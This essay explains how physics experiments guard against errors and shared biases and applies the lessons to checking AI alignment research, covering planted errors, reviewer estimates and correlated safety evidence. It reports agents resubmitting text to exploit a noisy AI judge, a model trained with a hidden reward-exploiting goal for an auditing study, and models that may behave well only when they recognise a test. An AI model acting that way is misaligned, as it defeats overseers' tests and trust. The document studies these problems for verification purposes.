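*Gravitational-Wave Detection using Multivariate Analysis* (2013) dates the "equinox event", a short burst, to 22 September 2007. The analysts who found it estimated that noise would produce something similar once in 43 years. But their several searches together amounted to 5.1 years of data, so the chance of noise producing such an event in at least one of them was roughly 10%. They neither claimed a signal nor ruled one out, according to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010). This was sensible, but it means they would not have announced a real burst of the same strength.

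The injectors also simulated a merger while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at the Louisiana detector. A data-quality rule excluded this period, so the signal never reached the main list of candidates (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2010, *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo*). The analysts had planned to search the excluded periods separately, but the collaboration revealed the simulated signal before they did. They later concluded that they would probably have pursued it, but the exercise could not test this because they already knew the signal was there.

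### What the fakes cost

These tests took a lot of expert time. The equinox event alone took 18 months, hundreds of teleconferences and thousands of e-mails, according to *The ghost in the machine*, Physics World's review of a book by the sociologist Harry Collins, who followed the work from inside. *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (Weinstein, 2017) describes how the tests also tempted people to assume that an exciting event was fake and get some sleep.

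Collins had a different complaint, about the physicists' secrecy in 2015. While they were still checking a signal they were almost sure was real, they kept journalists away by implying that it might be another fake. Collins calls this secrecy "totally unnecessary" in Times Higher Education's *Harry Collins is voting to back scientific values*.

A fake signal can also remain in the data after people have forgotten it was injected. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, searched old LIGO data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. The software estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate about once in a billion years. No list of injections included it. They eventually found the same signal in a channel that had controlled one of the mirrors, and concluded that it was an unrecorded blind test. The fake had gone unnoticed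 for 18 years because only one detector had been running at the time, and the searches of that period needed two.

The upgraded LIGO made no blind injections during its first observing run and planned none for later runs, according to *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016). It still moves the mirrors to create fake signals that test the equipment and software. Because everyone knows about these signals, they don't test people's judgement.

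### What 30 planted errors can show

LIGO planted too few signals to calculate a detection rate. If an alignment organization plants 30 errors and its reviewers catch 24, the measured detection rate is 80%, but chance could easily have made it higher or lower. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 63% to 90%.

The organization can use this rate to estimate how many natural errors remain. If the same reviewers found 40 natural errors, and natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the total is about 40/0.8 = 50, so about ten remain. Using the ends of the interval gives a range of about 4 to 23 remaining errors.

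A reviewer who catches all 30 errors in a test could still have a miss rate of up to about 10%, because a reviewer who misses 10% of errors has a 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% chance of catching all 30. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the reviewer would have to catch about 300 out of 300.

### Estimating from two reviewers

An organization can also make an estimate without planting anything, by having two people review the same work separately. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 20 errors, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all errors, then B's 15 errors are 60% of the total:

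total = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together they found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different errors, so about two remain unseen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and checking how many fish in the next catch are marked.

The formula assumes that B is just as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. This assumption fails when reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose the work contains 40 errors, and neither reviewer can recognize 15 of them. Of the other 25, A finds 80% and B independently finds 60%. A's list again has 20 errors, B's has 15, and they share 12. The estimate is still 25, but both reviewers have missed 17 errors instead of two.

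The estimate can be far too low even if every error has some chance of being found. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy errors and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, 16.4 of which the other also finds, which gives an estimated total of about 24.4. Together they find 23.6, so less than one error seems to remain when about 16 actually do.

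If A checks only code and B checks only statistics, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be too high instead of too low. False alarms also raise the estimate, because reviewers seldom share them. The method is most misleading when reviewers are alike, as copies of one AI model are.

### How many errors AI reviewers find

Researchers have begun to test AI reviewers by planting errors in scientific papers. In an early attempt in 2024, Liu and Shah put one error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven of the errors, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). *FLAWS* (2025) scaled the method up to 713 pairs of papers and errors, where each error invalidates one of the paper's claims.

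Two studies from November 2026 give more detailed results. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet et al., 2026) planted mistakes in mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency, ranging from subtle to blatant. It put only four in each copy of a paper, since a paper full of errors would be unrealistic.

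| Test | Planted errors | Best system | Weakest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | 100 | 71% | 30% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 70.6% | 2.3% or less |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 81.1% | 1.7% |

The choice of model mattered most. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points. The weakest systems were small models trained specifically for reviewing. Tools also helped. Claude found 79% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers by reading alone, and 91% when it could also run code. Citation errors in that field were much harder to catch. A system that had to open the cited papers caught 47% of them, and no other system caught more than 27%. Zubeldia and colleagues built that system, but they froze its design before choosing the papers. All these tests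 used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that objects to everything will find every planted error. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes three open models that reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, including one that did so for almost every article. To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review clean copies, and found false-positive rates below 10% for most. Litvak did not measure false alarms. The second-best system in that test made 704 comments on ten papers and found 66 planted errors, but nobody knows how many of its other comments were right. LIGO's analysts measured false alarms by shifting one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that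 any signal that still appeared in both had to be a coincidence.

Litvak's results also show how alike copies of a model are. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, while pooling all the general-purpose models raised the total to 91. If two runs of the best system served as the two reviewers in the formula above, and both found the same 71 errors, the estimated total would be 71 × 71 / 71 = 71. That would imply that no errors remained, when both runs had missed 29.

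All the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Without that statement, a careful reader should wonder whether the researchers had tried other measures and dropped the ones that failed. Reviewers may also fail to suspect that a run is missing, which is another reason to keep a provenance record for each of an agent's results.

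Reviewers also need to see how the work was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a test by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI research systems. With only the manuscript, they were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss on a balanced set of cases. With records of the work itself, they were right 81.5% of the time. Such records are often missing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) and found that 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

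### Searching a model for a planted flaw

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model as well as in a paper. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to have a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated systems that developers use to rate responses in training. They taught it about supposed quirks in these systems, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited quirks it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned the general goal.

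Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden goal by searching the training data, probing the model's behaviour and examining its internal workings. The fourth could only send the model messages, without access to its weights or training data, and failed. This fits the result from Luo and colleagues, although a detection rate based on four teams and one flaw isn't reliable.

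### Planting errors in alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for a whole body of alignment research. A red team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team would try to find them with the help of other agents. The researchers would record which kinds of error escape, how serious they are, and which review procedures work best. These records would be more useful than a single detection rate, because a review could catch most errors overall and still miss every error of one kind.

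The main difficulty is that planted errors may not resemble the errors agents make naturally. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them. The final set drew evenly on many categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. With agents the mismatch may be worse, because the mistakes that survive their training may be ones that few people would think to plant. If so, a test with ordinary planted errors will underestimate how many errors the review misses. A red team that tries hard to evade detection gives a more pessimistic figure, but it still covers only the errors the team can think of.

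Natural errors would make a better test if researchers could find enough of them. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) assembled 1,225 papers whose authors had withdrawn them and explained what was wrong. The collection includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed. An alignment organization could build a similar collection from its own agents' work. The faulty goodness-of-fit test that got past JFC's reviewers would be a good first entry, and the organization could plant the same mistake in other analyses.

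The stage at which an error is planted also affects how realistic it is. Most of the tests on papers edit a finished text, which may leave a clumsy sentence or a contradiction that reveals the edit. LIGO planted fake signals by moving the mirrors in its detectors, so the signals passed through every later step of measurement and analysis. An organization could likewise change a line of scoring code or mislabel some test data before an agent starts work. The wrong result would then come out of the agent's ordinary work, and the mistake would look much more like a natural one. Reviewers would need the code and logs to have a fair chance of finding it.

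Such tests need not take much of the human reviewers' time. If they fully review about 900 results a year, adding 30 results with planted errors increases their work by about 3%. AI reviewers could be tested on hundreds of them. But an unrecorded result with a planted error would be more dangerous in alignment research than at LIGO, because someone might use it as evidence that a model is safe. A person outside the research teams should keep a list of every planted error, and nobody should be able to cite a result in an overall safety assessment until that person has checked it against the list.

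## Repeating results independently and combining those that are not independent

Reviewers may find no trace of faulty equipment in the documents a team gives them, so scientists also want a second team to obtain the result independently. Although this is very expensive in high-energy physics, the Large Hadron Collider has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, partly so that each collaboration can check the other's results.

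AI agents make it easy to attempt the same work a second time. But copies of one model may make the same mistakes, in which case the second result adds little evidence to the first.

### The Higgs boson in two detectors

The Higgs boson was the last missing particle in the standard model, the theory of the known particles and forces. It decays almost at once, so physicists look for the particles it decays into. The clearest signs are pairs of photons, and groups of four electrons or muons, whose combined mass matches that of the Higgs boson.

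On 4 July 2012, ATLAS and CMS each announced a new particle at about 125 GeV. In the papers that followed, ATLAS reported a significance of 5.9 sigma and a mass of 126.0 GeV, and CMS reported 5.0 sigma and 125.3 GeV. Each mass had an uncertainty of about 0.6 GeV, so the two measurements agreed well.

Either result would have met the five-sigma threshold alone, but that threshold mainly guards against chance. The second detector was most useful for guarding against a fault in the first, against which the threshold gives little protection. A fault of this kind made OPERA's neutrinos appear to travel faster than light, and the neighbouring ICARUS experiment helped to rule that result out.

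The two detectors sit on opposite sides of a 27-kilometre ring and record different collisions. CMS measures photons with crystals that light up when a particle hits them, while ATLAS uses layers of lead in liquid argon. Each collaboration wrote its own software for reconstructing collisions, calibrated its own detector and ran its own review. Members were not supposed to share unreleased results with the other collaboration, although rumours circulated.

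The two experiments still had a lot in common. They got their protons from the same accelerator, relied on the same theoretical predictions of how often a Higgs boson should appear, used many of the same simulation programs, and followed a statistical procedure they had agreed on in 2011. Both also knew where to look, because each had reported a weak excess near 125 GeV in December 2011.

Whether this overlap matters depends on the claim. An error in the shared theory could have misled both collaborations about whether the particle appeared as often as the standard model predicts. But such an error is unlikely to have created a narrow bump at the same mass in two different detectors, so the evidence that a new particle existed was close to independent.

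The mass measurements were nearly independent too, because their main systematic errors came from calibrating each detector. By 2015, ATLAS had measured a mass about 1.5 GeV higher with photons than with four-particle decays, while in CMS the photon result was about 0.9 GeV lower than the four-particle one. A shared fault would probably have shifted both differences in the same direction. Combining the four measurements gave 125.09 ± 0.24 GeV.

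### When the second researcher is a copy

In Anthropic's April study, agents soon converged on similar ideas unless each started from a different direction. To measure this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the variety of ideas at each moment as a Shannon entropy:

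H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of active agents working on family i. The entropy is about 3.2 bits when nine agents work on nine different families and zero when all nine work on the same one. If seven worked on self-training and two on one other family, it would be about 0.8 bits.

The entropy fell quickly among the agents without assigned directions, which concentrated on self-training and a few other families. They also ended with lower scores than the agents assigned different directions. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison had only one team of nine per condition and Claude did the sorting.

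Assigning agents different directions helps them search for a method but does less to confirm that the method works. The nine agents still shared the same weights and scoring server. If a fault in the server had inflated scores, nine quite different ideas could all have appeared to succeed.

Reruns raise a similar problem. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact repeated two of its tasks. In one, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training would not remove it. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests for themselves. This surprised the team, so it ran the task again with one fewer agent. The new agents also decided that the score was useless, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

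The other task was to collect evidence that AI safety researchers were picking up their opinions from Claude. An AI judge scored the submissions. The agents found that its scores were noisy and resubmitted the same text until it scored well by luck. For the rerun, the team replaced Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, changed the number of agents, gave them 16 hours instead of six and did not intervene. The agents again exploited the noise in the judge's scores.

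Both groups also examined the same open-source testing software and noticed that one of its safety tests had a Claude model written into the code. Without anyone suggesting it, both then calculated what share of the software's changes Claude had written and made this their main evidence.

This coincidence mostly shows how alike the Claude models are, though a reader might reasonably have been impressed if two unconnected groups of people had arrived at such an unusual piece of evidence. A rerun can still establish that a result was not a fluke of one session, but it will also tend to reproduce the agents' mistakes. Arcadia Impact's evidence comes from two tasks, and all the agents were Claude models.

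Independence therefore comes in degrees, and an organization has to decide which kind a claim needs:

| What the second study changes | What it could catch |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | A lucky run |
| The code, written afresh from the original question | A programming mistake |
| The model, replaced with another company's | Blind spots that come from one company's training |
| The test data | A method that only fits one benchmark |
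| The kind of evidence, such as a model's internal workings instead of its answers | A false assumption behind every test that relies on answers |

A replication in genetics often changes little except the people in the sample, whereas ATLAS and CMS differed in most of the ways that mattered. Cheap agents make the first two rows easy, but the last row requires developing a second way of measuring the same property, which more computing power may not help much with.

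### Three models, one measurement

Moreno and colleagues tried the third row with JFC. They gave three models the same Higgs measurement, with the same instructions and data. Claude Opus 4.8 had obtained 1.20 ± 1.13 on a scale where the Standard Model predicts 1. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also got a value near 1 or somewhat above it. Claude Fable 5 got a negative value, meaning it found fewer events than it expected from background alone, but the value was still within about one standard deviation of 1.

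Moreno and colleagues call the results compatible but distinct. Compatibility is a weak test here because the uncertainties are so large that a value of 0, meaning no such decays, would also be compatible.

The three models also analysed the same collisions. To the extent that they selected the same events, random fluctuations in the data affected all three alike, so good analyses should have agreed much more closely than their stated uncertainties suggest. Much of the spread must therefore come from the agents' choices, such as which events to keep and how to estimate the background. An organization could use this spread as a rough measure of how much a result depends on such choices.

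It would need more runs, though, because with one run per model, nobody can tell whether two models differ more from each other than repeated runs of the same model do. The model that differed from the others was a Claude model, so even the assumption that models from one company give similar answers is uncertain here.

In a narrower check, the statistical model from the Opus run gave the same answer at every point when it was rebuilt in Combine, the software that CMS uses for its own results. The agreement makes an error in the calculation unlikely, but the check could not have revealed a wrong background estimate, because both versions would have used it.

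### Outside assessors

Results from agents built by three companies are not fully independent if the agents all report to one manager. A company that assesses its own models has an interest in finding them safe, so independence also requires people who work for a different organization.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the report's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were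 not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their second reading of the same evidence was useful, because examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not have found anything Anthropic might have overlooked in its models, just as a second analysis of CMS data could not reveal a fault in the CMS detector.

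Assessors with more access can gather evidence of their own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

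OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes asking outside teams to apply their own methods. The company went further in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Access | Right to publish |
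|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Closer access can give an evaluator evidence that other readers cannot check. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended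 on the redacted material, so readers know what kind of evidence they are missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim of very low risk in an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

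Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify much yet. Companies seldom make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face likewise said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

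Relying on the same outsider everywhere is also risky. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If METR's tests cannot detect some kind of deception, they will miss it at every company, and the four reassuring results will look like independent confirmations. Choosing several assessors, as OpenAI did, gives some protection, especially since one of them, Goodfire, specializes in examining how models work internally.

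### How much ten papers are worth

Suppose we want to combine n results that estimate the same quantity, each with standard deviation σ. Each result has some error of its own and some that it shares with the rest. The correlation between any two results, ρ, is the fraction of the variance σ² that comes from the shared error. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if ρ is 1, all the results have exactly the same error.

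Averaging reduces the individual errors because some are too high and others too low. It does nothing to the shared error. The variance of the average is therefore

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

If the results were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. Comparing the two gives the effective number of results, which is the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

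For ten papers with a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As the number of papers grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 it never exceeds two.

| Correlation | 10 papers | 100 papers | 1,000 papers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
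| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The second row matters most for agents. A correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice, makes almost no difference for ten papers but removes more than 90% of the apparent evidence for a thousand. An organization that uses agents to produce many studies therefore needs to know the correlation far more accurately than one that produces ten.

### Weighting unequal results

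Results usually differ in precision as well. Physicists often combine them with the best linear unbiased estimate, or BLUE, a weighted average whose weights add up to 1 and make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. For two results x₁ and x₂ with uncertainties σ₁ and σ₂, it is

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

w₂ = 1 − w₁

To combine more results, physicists put all the uncertainties and correlations into a table called the covariance matrix, V. The weights are then V⁻¹1 / (1ᵀV⁻¹1), where 1 is a column of ones.

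Suppose one result is 10 ± 1 and the other is 12 ± 2. If they are independent, the first gets a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and the combined value is 10.4 ± 0.9.

If the correlation is 0.8, the weights become 1.33 and −0.33, and the combined value is 9.3 ± 0.9, which is lower than either result. This happens because when the first result is wrong, the second tends to be wrong in the same direction and by more. Since the second is higher than the first, an error has probably pushed both of them up, and the true value is probably below both.

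Someone who used the wrong correlation would get the wrong answer and could not tell from the stated uncertainty, because it is 0.9 in both cases.

### The mass of the W boson

Physicists faced all these problems when they combined measurements of the W boson's mass. The standard model predicts this mass from other quantities, so a precise measurement tests the theory. In April 2022 the CDF collaboration, whose detector at Fermilab's Tevatron collider had stopped running in 2011, published a mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV. (An MeV is a thousandth of a GeV.) That was about seven sigma from the prediction of about 80,357 ± 6 MeV, even though CDF had hidden the answer from its analysts with a secret offset of up to 50 MeV in either direction.

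To measure the W boson's mass at these colliders, physicists use its decays into a neutrino and either an electron or a muon. The neutrino escapes undetected, so they compare the momentum of the electron or muon with simulations for different W masses. The simulations depend on how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. The experiments take this information from a few published models of the proton, so an error in one model could shift several results.

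A working group from the Tevatron and Large Hadron Collider experiments published its combinations in 2023. It used results from CDF and D0, both at the Tevatron, and from ATLAS and LHCb, along with an average from CERN's previous collider. The experiments had relied on different proton models, so the group first estimated what each would have found with the same one. It then varied the details of that model within their uncertainties to see how the results changed. A change that moves two results in the same direction contributes a positive correlation, and a change that moves them in opposite directions contributes a negative one.

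LHCb detects particles that fly off close to the beam, and errors in the proton model tend to shift its result in the opposite direction from ATLAS's. These errors partly cancel when the two results are averaged, which makes the pair more valuable than two independent results of the same precision. Alignment researchers might look for similar pairs, such as a test that tends to exaggerate deception and one that tends to miss it, where the same conditions cause both errors.

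| | W mass in MeV | Chance of such disagreement among the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 | |
| All results, 2023 | 80,394.6 ± 11.5 | 0.5% |
| All except CDF, 2023 | 80,369.2 ± 13.3 | 91% |
| ATLAS, 2024 | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 | |
| CMS, 2024 | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 | |

The uncertainty of a weighted average depends only on V, so it can be small whether or not the results agree. The group therefore also calculated how often results would disagree at least this much if all the stated uncertainties and correlations were right. For the full set this was 0.5%, and the group did not favour that average. It then left out each measurement in turn. Without CDF, the others agreed very well, and CDF's value was 3.6 sigma from their average.

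The group accepted an average of all the results that was less precise than CDF's own figure because it could not justify a more precise one. None of the proton models fitted other collision data well, and the group preferred one whose fit was better mainly because its uncertainties were larger.

Leaving out a result because it disagrees does not prove that it is wrong. The 2024 CMS measurement is better evidence, because it came from a different detector and collider, was almost as precise as CDF's, and agreed with the theory. If their errors are independent, CMS and CDF differ by more than five sigma. A positive correlation would make the gap more surprising, because shared errors cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. Even a perfect negative correlation would leave it at nearly four sigma. Correlations therefore cannot explain the disagreement, and at least one stated uncertainty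 is probably too small.

The 2024 ATLAS result adds less than it seems to, because ATLAS reanalysed 2011 collisions that it had already used for an earlier measurement. The 2023 combination included that measurement, so counting both the combination and the 2024 result would count the same collisions twice.

CMS now makes such overlaps easier to find. *Publishing full statistical models of CMS physics analyses* (Sekmen, 2024) reports that the collaboration decided in December 2023 to release the full statistical model behind each new analysis by default. The model gives the probability of the data for every value of the quantity being measured and of the "nuisance parameters", which represent uncertainties such as an imperfect calibration. CMS has common names for these parameters, so if two analyses list a calibration under the same name, the software can treat it as one shared unknown and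 nobody has to guess a correlation.

The first model CMS published was for its Higgs observation, so outsiders can now redo its combination of the five main types of decay. In January 2000, statisticians and physicists at a CERN workshop had unanimously supported publishing such models. Sekmen attributes the long delay to technical difficulties.

### Ten reassuring papers

An overall safety assessment also combines many results. Bowkis and colleagues warn that combining them can go wrong even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty. They imagine ten papers by agents, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, a theory in which training brings out one of the many characters that an AI model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

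Suppose, for illustration, that people initially think there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. If the papers instead have a correlation of 0.5, they count as only 1.8 independent papers, and the chance is still about 22%. A company might deploy the model at 0.1%, but would be unlikely to at 22%.

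Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments for one of its main claims, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely". They are based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. On each argument alone, Anthropic rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger overall verdict is reasonable only to the extent that the four arguments are independent.

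The alignment tests and the argument from earlier models may not be independent. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test would undermine the alignment tests, and might also undermine the argument from earlier models if Anthropic had judged those models by similar tests. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is a poor substitute for an independent check because Anthropic trained both the reviewer and the models under review.

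### Why the correlation is harder to estimate

The W boson group could calculate correlations because it knew what the experiments shared. It had a mathematical model of the proton with a limited number of adjustable parameters and could simulate how each parameter affected each result. Alignment researchers have nothing comparable. Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlation: the agents' common weights and training, the biases that human reviewers share, and the assumptions and methods of the research itself. Some overlaps are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique to examine an AI model. But nobody can list all the assumptions that two papers share, much less calculate how the results would change if each were false.

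A single ρ may also be misleading. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. For example, suppose we toss two fair coins and record whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Someone who checked only pairs would count three independent pieces of evidence, when there are only two.

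The correlations can change suddenly, too. A model might learn to influence its own training to preserve its aims, which researchers call gradient hacking. If many papers had assumed, correctly at the time, that models could not do this, they would all become unreliable at once. Particle physicists did not face this problem when they moved from the Tevatron to the Large Hadron Collider, because the proton stayed the same.

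Another difference is that the physicists could see a problem, because CDF's value was so far from the others that the average failed a standard test. If ten safety studies share a large error, they will tend to agree with one another and so pass the same test. Results that agree much more closely than their stated uncertainties predict can be a sign of shared error, but researchers can notice this only if the studies give numerical uncertainties.

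Agents do offer one way to measure part of the correlation, because people can run them repeatedly on problems with known answers. Suppose two agents are each wrong on 20% of the problems. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. If both are in fact wrong on 12%, the correlation is

ρ = (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5

An organization could compare copies of one model, agents with different instructions, and models from different companies in this way, and choose the combination with the lowest correlation. But the comparison would need problems with known answers, and agents may share more blind spots on questions that nobody can check.

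Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents carry out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. They prefer this to having an agent pick a few key papers, because people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. A small set of studies has fewer correlations to worry about, and people could check each study properly. A separate agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. But if the original papers share a mistake, new studies that score well may reproduce it.

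Researchers who build safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have proposed drawing the dependencies as a network, and Bowkis and colleagues think this could help. Combining this idea with the naming system at CMS suggests that each paper could list its main assumptions under common names, such as "the model did not recognize the test". Before anyone relied on an assessment, a person or agent would remove all the papers that depend on one assumption, check whether the conclusion still held, and repeat this for each of the other assumptions. The W boson group did much the same when it left out each experiment in turn.

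This works only for the assumptions people think to name. Even a named assumption can limit how safe a model can appear. In the example of the ten papers, suppose there is a 5% chance that their common theory is false and the papers therefore provide no evidence. The 50% starting estimate would still apply in that case, so the overall chance of scheming could not fall below 2.5%, compared with the 0.1% that the papers seemed to show. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would not lower that minimum, so the agents' time would be better spent testing the theory.

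## Letting disagreement delay or change a result

A shared assumption often goes unexamined until somebody objects to a result that depends on it. The others then have to decide whether to delay the result, even if the objector can't say exactly what is wrong. The physicists of OPERA, a neutrino experiment in Italy, faced this choice in 2011, when they seemed to have found neutrinos that travelled faster than light.

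### Sixty nanoseconds early

Neutrinos pass through rock almost unhindered, so CERN could aim a beam of them at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory, 730 kilometres away. It produced the beam by firing protons into a graphite target. The OPERA experiment at Gran Sasso mainly looked for neutrinos that had changed from one type into another, but its physicists could also measure the neutrinos' speed.

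The protons came in pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds, and nobody could tell which proton had produced a particular neutrino. The physicists therefore added up the recorded pulse shapes to find when neutrinos were likely to have set out. They then looked for the time shift that best matched this pattern to the arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos.

In September 2011 they announced that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Ma (2012), in *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation*, gives the statistical uncertainty as 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty as 7.4. Together they come to

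√(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds

so the result stood about six sigma from the speed of light. That is more than physicists require for a discovery, but the calculation included only the systematic errors that the team had thought of.

Evidence against the result soon appeared. Two theorists, Cohen and Glashow, argued that neutrinos moving faster than light should lose energy by giving off electron-positron pairs. Physicists at ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory and beam, searched for such pairs and found none.

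### A loose fibre and a fast clock

OPERA's physicists eventually found two faults in their own equipment. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes both in its corrected version of July 2012. One was in the 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre that carried timing pulses from a GPS receiver on the surface to a master clock underground. The fibre was not screwed in all the way, so less light reached the clock's receiver. The physicist Matt Strassler (2012) explains in *OPERA* that the voltage in the receiver then took longer to reach the level that triggered the clock. The clock started about 73 nanoseconds late, which made every neutrino appear to arrive early by the same amount. The team had measured the delay in the fibre in 2006 and 2007 but did not measure it again until December 2011.

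The clock also ran fast, gaining 124 nanoseconds per second. It restarted every 0.6 seconds, so a neutrino that arrived 0.1 seconds into a cycle appeared about 12 nanoseconds late, and one that arrived at the end appeared 74 nanoseconds late. CERN's neutrinos tended to arrive early in the cycle, so the clock error cancelled only part of the fibre error, leaving roughly the 60 nanoseconds that OPERA reported.

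*Have superluminal claims been put to rest?* (Commissariat, 2012) suggests that the fibre error alone might have produced a result too implausible to believe. This seems doubtful, because that result and the one actually reported would both have contradicted relativity.

### Why the repeat agreed

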